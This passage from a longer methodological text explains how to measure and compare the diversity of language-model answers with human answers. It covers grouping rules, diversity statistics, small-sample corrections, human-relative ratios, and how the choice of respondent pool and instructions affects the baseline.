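A value of 1 means two models are as similar to each other as one model is to itself, and 0 means they are no more similar than random pairs. The value was 0.905 when measured with embeddings but only 0.341 when measured by overlapping word sequences. Qiu and colleagues conclude that models produce similar content in different words.

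The comparison with random pairs has the same weakness as the original null in the Artificial Hivemind dispute, because answers to the same prompt share a topic. Qiu and colleagues measured distances of 0.895 for random pairs, 0.176 between models and 0.101 within a model, which give an N of 0.905. If the distance between models were 0.3, far greater than they found, N would still be 0.75. This makes the 0.905 less striking than it looks, and Qiu and colleagues recommend N only for ranking measures.

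Changes over time don't depend on that formula, and they also vary by level. Among 15 open models released from 2024 to 2026, the embedding distance between different models fell by 10.0%, while the distance by sentence matching rose by 9.6%. Models therefore appear to be converging by the first measure but moving apart by the second. The trend within individual models is clearer, with repetition increasing on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly. The study has no human-written answers, so it can't show how models compare with people.

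### Testing a rule on both samples

A rule for grouping answers should be tested on both human and model text if it will be used to compare the two. Researchers can draw pairs of human answers and pairs of model answers from the same prompts, then have several people judge whether the two answers in each pair mean the same thing. The judges shouldn't be told whether a person or a model wrote the answers, although length and layout will often reveal it. If the study also groups human and model answers together, the test should include pairs with one of each.

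The results should list false merges and missed matches separately for each source. With those rates, researchers can correct an observed share of matching pairs:

s = (observed − f) / (1 − f − q)

In the invented example with observed shares of 39% and 24.5%, this correction brings both samples back to 30%. Using one error rate for both would leave a false gap between them.

The test also needs enough labelled pairs. If a rule wrongly merges 10 out of 100 truly different pairs, the margin of error is about six percentage points either way. Measuring both error rates this precisely for both sources would take around 400 labelled pairs (100 truly matching and 100 truly different pairs from each source), four times as many as NoveltyBench used. Agreement between the human judges matters too, because no rule can be expected to agree with people more often than they agree with each other.

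Tevet and Berant's content test can also check a grouping rule without labeled pairs. Researchers can ask people to write some sets of answers with one idea and others with many, then have a model do the same. A sound rule should separate the two kinds of set equally well whether people or the model wrote them. For rules that compare answers in pairs, shuffling the answers and grouping them again shows how much the number of groups depends on the order of the answers.

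## Diversity statistics, sample size and the human-relative ratio

Even after the answers have been grouped, two reasonable statistics can rank the same samples in opposite orders. Suppose ten people and ten runs of a model answer one prompt. The people's answers form five groups of two. The model gives one answer five times and five other answers once each. The model's answers form six groups, one more than the people's, but half of them are the same. Which sample counts as more varied depends on how much weight the statistic gives to rare answers.

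### Groups, entropy and collisions

The simplest statistic is the *number of groups*, S. NoveltyBench's distinct score is a count of this kind. S gives an answer that occurs once as much weight as one that occurs 47 times, so it is very sensitive to rare answers, including false ones created by typos and other grouping errors.

Shannon entropy, H, which earlier separated within-person from between-person variation, also takes account of how common each answer is. *Collision probability* is the chance that two answers drawn at random fall in the same group, so a higher value means less variety. If pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, then

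κ = Σᵢ pᵢ²

Squaring the shares makes common answers dominate the total. An answer with a 50% share adds 0.25, while one with a 10% share adds only 0.01. Entropy lies between the other two measures in its sensitivity to rare answers.

The three statistics have different scales, but each converts into an effective number of equally common answers. The effective number is 2^H for entropy and 1/κ for collision probability, while the number of groups needs no conversion. All three belong to one family, the Hill numbers:

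D(q) = (Σᵢ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q))

Setting q to 0 gives the number of groups. As q approaches 1, the result approaches 2^H, and setting q to 2 gives 1/κ. A larger q puts more weight on common answers.

| Statistic | People (2, 2, 2, 2, 2) | Model (5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 5 | 6 |
| Entropy | 2.32 bits | 2.16 bits |
| Effective number from entropy | 5 | 4.5 |
| Collision probability | 0.20 | 0.30 |
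| Effective number from collisions | 5 | 3.3 |

The people's effective number is 5 throughout because their groups are equally large. The model's is higher in the first row and lower in the rest. Both rankings are correct. Someone who reads all ten answers finds more ideas in the model's list, but two users who each ask once are more likely to get the same answer from the model than from two of the people.

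Jost, in *Entropy and diversity*, argues that raw entropies are not themselves diversities and that ecologists should convert them to effective numbers. Twenty equally common answers are twice as varied as ten, but their entropy is only 30% higher (4.32 bits compared with 3.32). The effective number doubles, from 10 to 20. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, chose the entropy-based effective number partly for this reason when they measured how many different factual claims language models make.

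Real data don't always produce a reversal like the one in the table. In *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025), a study of news articles, entropy and collision probability gave the same ranking of the human and model texts. The result did reverse with the unit of analysis. People were more varied than every model in their grammatical constructions but less varied than most of them in vocabulary.

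### Average distance and the Vendi score

*Mean pairwise distance* skips the grouping step and averages the distance over all pairs of answers, whereas Tevet and Berant's formula averages similarity. If the distance were 0 within a group and 1 between groups, the average would be the share of pairs that don't collide. It therefore responds mostly to common answers and levels off as variety grows. In a large sample, ten equally common and completely different ideas give 0.90, and twenty give 0.95. When Su and colleagues replaced some of their news sample with other sources, the mean distance rose by about a sixth, from 0.812 to 0.952, while the Vendi score more than doubled.

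Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, designed that score as an effective number that works from similarities. The calculation starts with a table K of the similarity between every pair of n answers, with 1 for an answer compared with itself. Dividing the table by n and computing its eigenvalues, λ, shows how the sample's variation is spread over independent directions. The score is the effective number of those directions:

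Vendi = exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

If similarity is 1 within groups and 0 between them, the Vendi score equals the effective number from entropy, which is 5 for the ten people and 4.5 for the model. But the similarity between embeddings of answers to one prompt is rarely close to 0. Suppose that ten answers express ten different ideas and every pair has a similarity of 0.7, about the level that the critics of *Artificial Hivemind* found between different ideas. The Vendi score would then be 3.2 instead of 10. The score therefore doesn't count ideas, and two scores are comparable only if they come from the same embedding model and samples of the same size. *Cousins of the Vendi Score* (2023) extends the method to the other Hill numbers, which lets researchers choose how much weight to give common answers.

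Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested whether 21 diversity measures could correctly rank sets of 10,000 items that differed in the number of categories, how evenly the items fell into them, or how different the categories were. Mean pairwise distance did well on simulated data, but its average correlation with the true order fell by about half on sentences from Wikipedia, so they advise against using it. Their best single choice was graph entropy, followed by the Vendi score. Graph entropy adds up how evenly each text's distances to the other texts are spread.

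That advice may not carry over to fifty answers to one prompt, since the smallest set of sentences tested covered ten topics. The results also changed with the embedding model, and mean distance did reasonably well on two of the three tests with one alternative model. Graph entropy is a sum over texts, so it grows with the sample and can't be used to compare samples of different sizes.

### What small samples miss

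The entropy of n answers can't exceed log₂ n, because they can form at most n groups. For ten answers the limit is 3.32 bits, however varied the source is. The same limit applies to ten people's replies on X.

Samples usually understate diversity long before they reach this limit, because they miss rare answers. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, calculate that if the groups' popularity falls off in a typical way, a sample of ten answers will probably miss at least one group whenever there are more than four. Entropy computed directly from observed shares is therefore too low on average. According to *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors*, sample size strongly affects the number of groups, moderately affects the entropy-based effective number and weakly affects the collision-based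 one.

*Rarefaction* removes the advantage of a larger sample by calculating what a smaller one would have contained. The expected number of groups in m answers drawn from n is

E[S(m)] = Σᵢ [1 − choose(n − nᵢ, m) / choose(n, m)]

nᵢ is the size of group i, and choose(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b items from a. In the invented tree lists, fifty people named twelve trees and fifty model runs named three, a ratio of 4. Ten of those people would name 5.8 trees on average. A researcher who compared ten people with fifty model runs would therefore find 5.8 trees against 3 and conclude that people were about twice as varied. If the model also had ten runs, its expected count would be 1.6 and the ratio would be 3.7.

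Collision probability has a simpler remedy. The formula Σᵢ pᵢ² includes pairs in which an answer meets itself, and these always match. Leaving them out gives an unbiased estimate:

κ̂ = Σᵢ nᵢ(nᵢ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

In the ten-answer example, κ falls from 0.20 to 0.11 for people and from 0.30 to 0.22 for the model. The expected value of this estimate is the same at every sample size, so the two samples don't need to be the same size, although small samples still give noisy estimates. If no two answers match, κ̂ is 0 and its reciprocal, the effective number, is infinite.

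### Estimating the answers nobody gave

Answers that occur once carry information about those that haven't occurred yet. If f₁ groups contain exactly one answer, the Good–Turing estimate of *coverage* is

coverage = 1 − f₁/n

Coverage is the share of the source's full distribution that belongs to answers already seen. Four of the fifty people named a tree that nobody else did, so coverage is 0.92, and the next person has about an 8% chance of naming a new tree. A related estimate called Chao1 also uses f₂, the number of groups with exactly two answers:

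estimated groups = S + ((n − 1)/n) × f₁² / (2f₂)

With two such groups, the estimate is about 16 trees, four more than the respondents named. *The Rest is Silence* (2025), which applies the method to music, notes that Chao1 is a lower bound, so there may be many more. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) warns that Good–Turing estimates of unseen items can vary wildly from sample to sample and uses a smoothed version. Grouping errors also inflate the estimate of unseen items when a typo is counted as a separate answer that appears only once.

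Coverage can also correct entropy. The Chao–Shen estimator multiplies each observed share by the coverage, then gives extra weight to groups that a sample of this size could easily have missed:

H = −Σᵢ c pᵢ ln(c pᵢ) / (1 − (1 − c pᵢ)ⁿ)

where c is the estimated coverage. McCabe and colleagues tested it on ten answers from each of five small models, using an estimate from 100 answers as the standard. On biomedical questions, the mean squared error was between 1.64 and 2.04 for uncorrected entropy and between 0.96 and 1.31 for Chao–Shen. Their own variant reduced it to between 0.69 and 0.83.

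This correction reverses the entropy result in the ten-answer example, giving an effective number of 6.1 for people and 9.3 for the model. Half of the model's answers occurred once, so the estimator treats half of the model's distribution as unseen. No human answer occurred only once, so it treats none of the human distribution as unseen, which is hard to believe after ten answers. The unbiased collision estimate still gives people the higher effective number, 9.0 against 4.5, but the difference is based on five matching pairs for people and ten for the model, out of 45 pairs each. Ten answers from each source are too few to show which is more diverse.

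Even with equal sample sizes, a comparison can understate the gap in diversity. Wright and colleagues explain that the same number of answers may capture nearly everything a repetitive source produces but only part of what a varied one does. They therefore reduced their samples to equal coverage instead of equal size. They compared 70 million claims from the output of 27 models on 155 topics with a baseline of the top 40 Google results for each topic. Every model was less varied than the search results. The search samples mostly had lower coverage than the models' samples, so the true gap is probably larger. However, web pages aren't a sample of people answering the same prompt, and Google may rank a page highly partly because it differs from the other results.

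### Resampling people and prompts

Any measured gap needs a margin of error, but standard formulas fail here because each answer appears in many pairs, so the pairs aren't independent. This problem affects the tiny p-values in Wenger and Kenett's comparison of seven models. Researchers usually use the *bootstrap* instead. They draw a new sample at random from the observed one, putting each item back after drawing it, and recalculate the statistic. They repeat this many times and take the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval.

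Sampling should match how the data were collected. If people gave different numbers of answers, drawing answers directly gives more weight to those who gave more. It also produces pairs in which both answers come from one person, who may repeat a favourite theme. Drawing a person first and then one of that person's answers weights people equally and avoids nearly all same-person pairs. If the same people answered several prompts, each draw should keep a person's answers together across prompts.

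An interval that comes from resampling people on three fixed prompts describes only those three prompts. To generalise to other stories or objects, researchers also have to resample the prompts, because prompts vary too. This requires a good number of prompts, since an interval from resampling only three would be too unreliable to help much. Wright and colleagues resampled their 155 topics in this way.

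### Excess crowding relative to people

Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, combine most of these steps in a test that compares a model with people before anyone uses the model to write. They define *crowding*, κ, as the mean similarity K between pairs of answers from the same source, where K runs from 0 to 1. If K is 1 for answers in the same group and 0 otherwise, κ is the collision probability.

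Two formulas compare the model (A) with people (H):

Δ = max(0, κ_A − κ_H)

ρ = (1 − κ_A) / (1 − κ_H)

Δ is the *excess crowding*, the amount by which the model's answers are more alike than people's. The *human-relative ratio* ρ is the model's diversity divided by human diversity on the same prompt. A ratio of 1 means the two are equally diverse, and a lower ratio means the model's answers are more crowded than people's.

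The human answers came from three places:

- 87 short stories by different authors on the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, in reply to three prompts. One asked for a horror story of at most 100 words, one for a story about a parachute that fails to open, and one for a character's life followed by its last ten seconds.
- 3,047 unusual uses for a shoe, a button, a key, a wooden pencil and a car tyre, from 109 people in an earlier creativity study.
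- 659 slogans for a new smartphone, which 95 people in the United States wrote for the study in three minutes each.

GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each gave 50 independent answers per prompt at temperature 1. For the object uses and slogans, Azad and Baten drew one answer per selected participant, so that people who wrote a lot counted no more than others. They used equal numbers of human and model answers in each draw and weighted prompts equally within each task. The instructions matched less closely, since people listed several uses or slogans while each model request asked for one.

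Their main similarity measure rescales the cosine similarity of two embeddings:

K = (1 + cos) / 2

All nine combinations of task and model fell below parity:

| Task | Model | Excess crowding Δ | Ratio ρ (95% interval) | ρ with personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | GPT-5.4 | 0.186 | 0.372 (0.338–0.408) | 0.616 |
| Stories | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.151 | 0.486 (0.441–0.533) | 0.699 |
| Stories | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.164 | 0.446 (0.406–0.490) | 0.724 |
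| Object uses | GPT-5.4 | 0.190 | 0.526 (0.499–0.548) | 0.507 |
| Object uses | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.275 | 0.309 (0.277–0.340) | 0.739 |
| Object uses | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.142 | 0.645 (0.612–0.677) | 0.766 |
| Slogans | GPT-5.4 | 0.331 | 0.179 (0.096–0.275) | 0.927 |
| Slogans | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.132 | 0.673 (0.596–0.734) | 0.960 |
| Slogans | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.136 | 0.660 (0.562–0.746) | 0.926 |

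Converted back to plain cosine similarity, the average between two people's uses for an object was 0.20, and the average between two of Claude's was 0.75. *Artificial Hivemind* lacked this kind of human comparison, although it used different prompts and a different embedding model. The least diverse model depends on the task. GPT-5.4 has the lowest ratio for stories and slogans, and Claude has the lowest for object uses.

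The intervals are narrow, but Azad and Baten describe resampling only answers, not prompts, and the slogan result comes from a single prompt. Drawing with replacement also introduces a small bias, because the same answer can appear twice in a sample and that pair then counts as a perfect match. This affects about 2% of pairs among 50 model answers. It probably explains why the crowding values in their separate sample-size check give Claude a ratio of 0.315 for object uses instead of 0.309. The bias is too small to change any of the conclusions.

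In the same check, the models' crowding changed by at most about 0.1% when the sample grew from 40 to 50 answers. Human crowding on the stories changed by 2% between 25 and 35 stories, probably because only one of the three prompts had 35 human stories. The models' flat curves show that 50 answers are enough to estimate average similarity, but not that they include most of a model's ideas, since an unbiased average over pairs should stay level even when many rare answers are missing.

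Azad and Baten also estimate what crowding costs a writer when X other people use the same model. They express the cost as a fraction of the value of being distinctive:

cost = 1 − exp(−XΔ)

With ten other users, the cost ranges from 73% to 96%. These figures depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. Using plain cosine similarity instead of the rescaled version would double every Δ without changing ρ, raising the cost for Claude's object uses with one other user from 24% to 42%. The formula shows how crowding could add up as more people adopt a model, but the percentages aren't predictions.

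### Personas and temperature

The last column of the table shows the results of adding a personality to the prompt. Azad and Baten combined five personality traits, each with two options, into 32 profiles and asked the model to write as a person with each one. The ratio rose in eight of nine cases. For GPT-5.4's slogans, it rose from 0.179 to 0.927. For Claude's slogans, it reached 0.960, and the interval included parity. The exception was GPT-5.4 on object uses, where the change was −0.018 (95% interval −0.053 to 0.017).

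The persona sample mixes answers to 32 prompts, so part of the gain in diversity comes from varying the prompt. A company could get some of this variety by assigning profiles to its users at random, but someone who types the plain request without a profile still gets an answer from the narrower distribution. The study didn't test whether the persona answers were as good as the others.

Raising the temperature helped less. From the lowest to the highest setting, the ratio rose in all nine cases, by between 0.014 and 0.254, though at every step in only six. Each temperature had ten answers per prompt. The temperature ranges also differed, from 0.3 to 1.0 for Claude and from 0.7 to 1.3 for the other two models, so the gains don't show which model responds most to temperature.

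### Why the ratio depends on the measure

Azad and Baten repeated the comparison with other measures of similarity. For stories, they embedded one-sentence plot summaries, which raised the ratios to between 0.509 and 0.594. For slogans, GPT-5.4 scored 0.368 on shared words and 0.305 on shared three-letter sequences. For object uses, they had a language model sort human and model answers into concepts, so that crowding became the probability that two answers express the same use:

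| Object uses | ρ, embeddings | ρ, concepts (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.526 | 0.866 (0.833–0.894) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.309 | 0.715 (0.665–0.759) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.645 | 0.938 (0.920–0.953) |

All three models are less diverse than humans on both measures and rank in the same order, which makes the basic finding more convincing. But Claude seems to have less than a third of human diversity by one measure (0.309) and nearly three quarters by the other (0.715). Both ratios come from the same answers, so a reader can't compare ratios from studies that used different measures and conclude that the model with the higher ratio is more varied.

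The two measures capture different things, since embeddings also respond to shared wording and tone. The formula itself adds to the difference. When people rarely give the same answer, 1 − κ_H is close to 1, and a model can repeat itself a good deal before ρ falls far. Two invented cases have the same ratio:

| Prompt | κ, people | κ, model | ρ | Effective number, people | Effective number, model |
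|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many possible answers | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.74 | 20 | 3.3 |
| Few possible answers | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 2 | 1.6 |

In the first case, two answers from the model match six times as often as two answers from people, and the model's effective number of answers is a sixth of the human one. The ratio of 0.74 makes this gap look small. On the same prompt, a model that chose evenly between two answers would still score 0.53.

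The same arithmetic helps interpret Claude's ratio of 0.715. Human diversity can't exceed 1, so Claude's own diversity, 1 − κ_A, can't exceed about 0.715 on average. Even after allowing for the small resampling bias, a random pair of its answers must name the same use at least 27% of the time. Its collision-based effective number of uses is therefore below four, from fifty attempts at finding unusual uses for an object. For Gemini, the concept ratio limits excess crowding to 0.062, less than half the 0.142 found with embeddings. With ten other users, its estimated loss would be at most 46% instead of 76%.

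Researchers who report ρ should therefore also report both crowding values and the measure they are based on. For grouped answers, readers can then use the two collision probabilities to calculate the effective numbers of answers and see whether a ratio of 0.74 means a drop from 20 to 3.3 or from 2 to 1.6.

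## Who the human respondents are

Suppose two communities each use four answers to a prompt equally often and have no answer in common. Each community has an effective number of 4, and an equal mix of the two has 8. A model that gives six answers equally often is more varied than either community but less varied than the mix. Two researchers using the same grouping rule and the same statistic could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the model is more varied than people, because one recruited from a single community and the other from both.

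Overlap between the communities weakens the effect:

| Answers in common, out of four | Effective number of the equal mix, from entropy | From collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 6.7 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |

The mixed pool is still more diverse than the model if the communities share one answer, but not if they share two. The proportions also matter. If the communities share no answers, the smaller one must make up more than 14% of the respondents for the entropy-based number to exceed 6, and more than 21% for the collision-based number to do so.

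For collision probability, the calculation for any two communities A and B is

κ(pool) = a²κ(A) + b²κ(B) + 2ab κ(A,B)

Here a and b are the communities' shares of the pool, κ(A) is the chance that two members of A match, κ(B) is the same chance for B, and κ(A,B) is the chance that a member of A matches a member of B. In the example, κ(A) and κ(B) are 0.25 and κ(A,B) is 0, so a pool split equally between the communities has a collision probability of 0.125. Widening the pool changes the verdict when the model's collision probability lies between the narrow pool's and the wide pool's.

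A pool of respondents from several communities is always at least as varied as those communities are on average. A model that is less varied than every community is therefore less varied than any mix of them. But a model can be more varied than every community and still less varied than the mix, so a claim that a model matches human variety needs a broader pool than a claim that it falls short.

Widening a pool of respondents can also reduce the variety of its answers. If the second community always gives the same one of the first community's four answers, adding that community lowers the entropy-based number from 4 to 2.9.

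### Language and country

Nationality probably matters a great deal when people are asked to name a country. In Parikh's norms, 66% of the American students named the United States first, so two of them picked at random would both name it 44% of the time. If students in another country named their own country just as often, and neither group named the other's, two people picked at random from an equal mix would name the same one of the two countries only 22% of the time.

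The multilingual study by Davey and colleagues has 30 prompts in each of 13 languages. Volunteers wrote about three answers to each prompt, or roughly 90 per language. The table gives the similarity between two answers from the same model minus the similarity between two people's answers, averaged over 23 models. The last column measures similarity by overlap in four-character sequences instead of by embeddings.

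| Language | Gap in embedding similarity | Gap in shared character sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.270 | 0.142 |
| English | 0.251 | 0.174 |
| French | 0.231 | 0.149 |
| Spanish | 0.225 | 0.182 |
| Catalan | 0.221 | 0.141 |
| Japanese | 0.217 | 0.160 |
| Polish | 0.213 | 0.139 |
| Chinese | 0.209 | 0.120 |
| Italian | 0.187 | 0.166 |
| German | 0.180 | 0.177 |
| Vietnamese | 0.170 | 0.147 |
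| Brazilian Portuguese | 0.147 | 0.140 |
| Basque | 0.076 | 0.001 |

All the gaps are positive, although Basque's is close to zero in the last column, so the direction of the result doesn't depend on which of these languages is chosen. The size of the gap varies by language, but the ranking changes with the measure. German ranks tenth by embeddings and second by shared characters, and only Basque kept its rank under every measure that Davey and colleagues tried.

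The differences between languages also reflect more than how their speakers differ. Volunteers wrote separate prompts in each language, so the topics vary, and a few prolific volunteers could shape a baseline of 90 answers. Ten of the 13 languages are European, and none comes from South Asia.

Davey and colleagues also found that the better a model handled a language, the less varied its answers in that language tended to be. They measured competence by having 21 of the models translate 1,012 English sentences into each of the other 12 languages, then scoring the results against reference translations. When competence was one standard deviation higher, the gap between model and human similarity was 0.036 to 0.039 larger, depending on the embedding model. That is sizeable compared with the average gaps, which were between 0.143 and 0.200.

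Weak models may look varied because their output breaks down. The association remained when the researchers dropped the cases in which a model often replied in the wrong language. It shrank to between 0.023 and 0.029 when they instead controlled for the rate of correct-language replies, so language errors may account for part of it but probably not all.

The association holds between models within a language. When Davey and colleagues averaged over models, languages in which the models were more competent didn't have larger gaps (a correlation of 0.06), so the association doesn't explain why Russian and Basque differ. The researchers also didn't change any model's competence, so they don't claim that learning a language better causes the loss of variety. If the pattern continues, though, newer models answering the same prompts may show a wider gap from a human baseline collected today.

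### National samples on a rating scale

*Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) used earlier survey data from 598 European Americans and Latin Americans, who rated how strongly they would express 12 emotions in four everyday situations, on a scale from 1 to 6. Six models answered the same questions 190 times each as a person from the United States, Mexico or Chile, with the Mexican and Chilean versions in Spanish. On one measure, two of the models matched or exceeded human variety for the Latin American samples.

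The researchers calculated the effective number of scale points from entropy:

| Country | People | Average of the six models |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.94 | 2.79 |
| Mexico | 5.26 | 3.30 |
| Chile | 5.26 | 3.23 |

Phi 4 and Qwen 3 32B reached or passed the human figure for one emotion, "friendly feelings", when they answered as Latin Americans, but the models' averages remain well below people's in all three countries. Changing the human sample from the United States to Mexico or Chile raises the human figure by only 6%.

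This small national difference may not carry over to free text. A six-point scale can't produce an effective number above 6, and each national sample is already close to that limit, so combining them could add little even if people in different countries felt very differently. Open-ended answers have no such limit, so combining two communities can double the variety found in either one. Unlike ratings, open-ended answers also need a grouping rule and can include ones nobody else thought of. Ratings also vary among people who feel the same, because some favour the ends of a scale and others the middle.

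At a higher temperature, Qwen used more of the rating scale but reproduced fewer of the cultural patterns in the human data. A model's responses can vary as much as people's without varying in the same ways, and this is just as possible with horse names as with ratings.

### High scores and varied answers

Most comparisons between kinds of people report average creativity scores, which don't measure how much respondents differ. Wenger and Kenett provide some of the few data on both averages and variation. They compared their 102 Prolific participants with people who had taken the same tests in earlier studies (92 for alternative uses, 146 for forward flow and 141 for divergent association). The earlier participants had higher originality scores on all three tests, but the Prolific participants varied more from person to person on forward flow and divergent association, and less on alternative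 uses.

A pool with better scores can therefore be less varied. The earlier participants took the tests in person, so other differences between the pools may have contributed. As in the main comparison, the differences in spread are less certain than the significance tests suggest.

The choice of human pool can also change whether people or models score higher on average. On the divergent association task, Wenger and Kenett's Prolific participants averaged 75.3 and the models averaged 80.1 (on a scale where 100 means no similarity between the words). Zhuo, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*, report an average of 80.86 for 26,585 people from 159 countries, which is slightly above the same models' average. Both studies used the same set of word embeddings, but they may have handled invalid words differently, so the 5.6-point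 gap between the human averages may not come entirely from differences between the participants.

Large samples also let researchers compare models with the highest-scoring people. *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) compared scores on the task from 100,000 people with those of models released between January 2023 and June 2025. Several models beat the human average, but none reached the average of the top half, quarter or tenth of people.

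That result is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers selected the top half of people by their scores on this same test and compared them with all of a model's runs, good and bad. If scores follow a bell curve, the average of the top half is at about the 79th percentile, so a model could outscore 75% of people and still fall below that average. GPT-4's average score at its highest temperature was higher than 72% of people's scores.

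*Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models* (Chen and Ding, 2023) found in an earlier test that GPT-4 outscored 96% of people. That test used greedy decoding as well as a different human sample, so the difference between 72% and 96% can't be attributed to the human samples alone.

These percentiles are a poor guide to spread. In the word lists from Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues, GPT-4 scored higher than most people but was far more repetitive. It included "microscope" in 70% of its lists, and a later version, GPT-4-turbo, included "ocean" in more than 90%. The most common word in people's lists was "car", at 1.4%. Two GPT-4 lists chosen at random would both contain "microscope" about half the time, while two people's lists would both contain "car" about once in 5,000 pairs.

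### Professionals, students and the general public

Comparisons with professionals have the same limitation. *Deep Associations, High Creativity* (2025) compares models with two groups who had taken an association test with the same starting words. Leading models scored about as well as a representative sample of American adults and lower than professional actors. The choice of human group therefore changes how models compare on average creativity, but these scores don't show whether two actors' answers differ more from each other than two other people's do.

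Writing studies suggest something similar. *Echoes in AI* (2025) describes one in which buyers preferred ChatGPT's product ideas to those of business students, and another in which expert writers judged models' stories less creative than professionals' stories. Professionals may be a harder standard than students, but the tasks could also explain the difference, since inventing a product and writing a story take different skills. Neither result concerns how varied a group's work is as a whole.

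On the alternative uses task, *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* (2025) lists a 2023 study by Haase and Hanel in which 9.4% of people were more creative than the most creative chatbot. *A large-scale evaluation of the collaborative potential of human and machine creativity* found that models were no more creative on average than diverse groups of people, and that people did better at the top end of the scores. These findings matter when looking for the single best idea, but anyone worried about thousands of users getting the same idea needs to know how often the ideas match.

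*Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) argues that comparing "humans" with "machines" is too simple, and it divides people into more and less creative groups. Its survey of earlier comparisons includes one study of just 20 psychology students, who worked in pairs. Separating more and less creative people is a good idea, but a study of output diversity should report both the spread and the average score within each group.

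Expertise could widen or narrow the spread of responses. Professional writers may know more plots and avoid the obvious one, but they may also share the conventions of their training. To find out, researchers could give professionals, students and crowdworkers the same prompts under the same conditions and calculate the collision probability within and between groups, which none of these expert comparisons does.

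### Other differences between pools

Age and education, like nationality, could matter if different groups know or prefer different answers. People aged 20 and 60 would probably answer a question about a favourite song differently, but not one about the days of the week. Wenger and Kenett's participants were fairly young, with 53% under 35, but their main results combine all participants. Zhuo and colleagues' participants averaged 41 years old. Comparing the two pools can't be used to estimate the effect of age, since they also differ in many other ways.

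NoveltyBench used its own authors as human respondents. They shared a workplace and knew that the study measured variety, so their data can't separate the effect of sharing a workplace from the effect of knowing the purpose. A simple test would be to give the same prompts to colleagues who don't know the study's purpose and to strangers, half of whom know it.

People also choose whether to join a respondent pool. Prolific participants sign up to take paid studies, and Wenger and Kenett accepted only fluent English speakers with approval ratings above 95. The volunteers in Davey and colleagues' study chose to help build a chatbot, and the writers in D K and Hatzel's comparison chose to post stories on a forum. Each kind of selection leaves out people who might have answered differently, and could also remove careless or off-topic answers that would inflate the human spread. Overall, selection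 could raise or lower diversity, and these studies didn't measure its effect.

### Choosing a target population

The pool should represent whichever population the conclusion is about:

| Target population | Reason to choose it | How to weight the answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model's users | The question is how much variety people lose by asking the model | By how often each group of users sends this kind of prompt |
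| Experts | The model would replace professional work, such as writing exercises for a curriculum | By each specialty's share of the work, with no weight for non-experts |
| A nation | The model stands in for survey respondents | By census shares for age, education and region |
| The world | The claim is about people in general | By each country's or language's share of the world's adults |

For claims that chatbots make people's ideas more alike, the best respondents are usually the chatbots' users, because the model's answers replace theirs. But the mix of users can change quickly, and the developer may be the only one with good records of who they are.

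*Weighting* corrects a sample whose proportions differ from the target's. Each person's weight w is their group's share of the target population divided by its share of the sample. The weighted collision probability is

κ(weighted) = Σ wᵢwⱼK(i,j) / Σ wᵢwⱼ

The sums run over all pairs of different people, and K(i,j) is 1 if their answers match and 0 otherwise. Suppose a researcher recruits 80 people from community A in the opening example and 20 from community B, although the target population is evenly split between the two. Without weights, the effective number is about 5.9, just below the model's 6. With a weight of 0.625 for each member of A and 2.5 for each member of B, it rises to about 8, and people are clearly more varied than the model.

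The correction reduces precision because the result now depends heavily on 20 people. By a common approximation, the 100 weighted respondents give about as much precision as 64 unweighted ones. Weighting also can't represent a group that supplied no answers, so responses from eight American computer scientists can't be weighted to represent the world.

Researchers who aren't sure which target population their readers care about can publish the collision probability within each group and between each pair of groups. Readers can then put their own proportions into the formula for a mixed pool. If the model is less varied than every group, it is also less varied than the mixed pool, whatever proportions readers choose.

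A worldwide comparison also has to cover several languages. Davey and colleagues' overall gap of 0.200 is an average of comparisons within single languages, with Basque weighted as heavily as English. Weighting by speakers would probably change little, since the four languages with the most native speakers in their set (Chinese, Spanish, English and Portuguese) have an average gap of 0.208. Neither average is a comparison with one worldwide pool of responses. Building one would require a rule for grouping responses that express the same idea in different languages.

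They would also have to ask the model in all those languages. A parent in Santiago who asks in Spanish for a bedtime hero's name may get a different one from a parent in Boston who asks in English. Comparing people from both cities with the answers to a single English prompt would miss any variation in the model's answers across languages.

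## How instructions change the spread of answers

The same group of people can give repetitive or varied answers depending on what a researcher asks them to do. In a November 2025 experiment, two Americans asked to name something simple, such as a city or a flower, gave the same answer 14% of the time. The rate was 31% among people trying to match a stranger's answer and 3.5% among those trying to avoid it. Any of these figures could serve as a human baseline, so the baseline depends partly on the instructions researchers write.

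### Matching a stranger

This kind of experiment comes from research on *focal points*, the answers people settle on when they want to agree but can't communicate. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, put the same questions to people under two instructions. One group could answer in any way they wished. The researchers paired each member of the other group with an unknown person in the room and set them the goal of giving the same answer. Geurts (2015), in *Common salience*, reproduces some of the results:

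| Question | Answer | Free choice | Trying to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any flower | rose | 35.2% | 66.7% |
| Any year | 1990 | 6.8% | 61.1% |
| Any colour | blue | 38.6% | 27.8% |
| Any colour | red | 33.0% | 58.9% |
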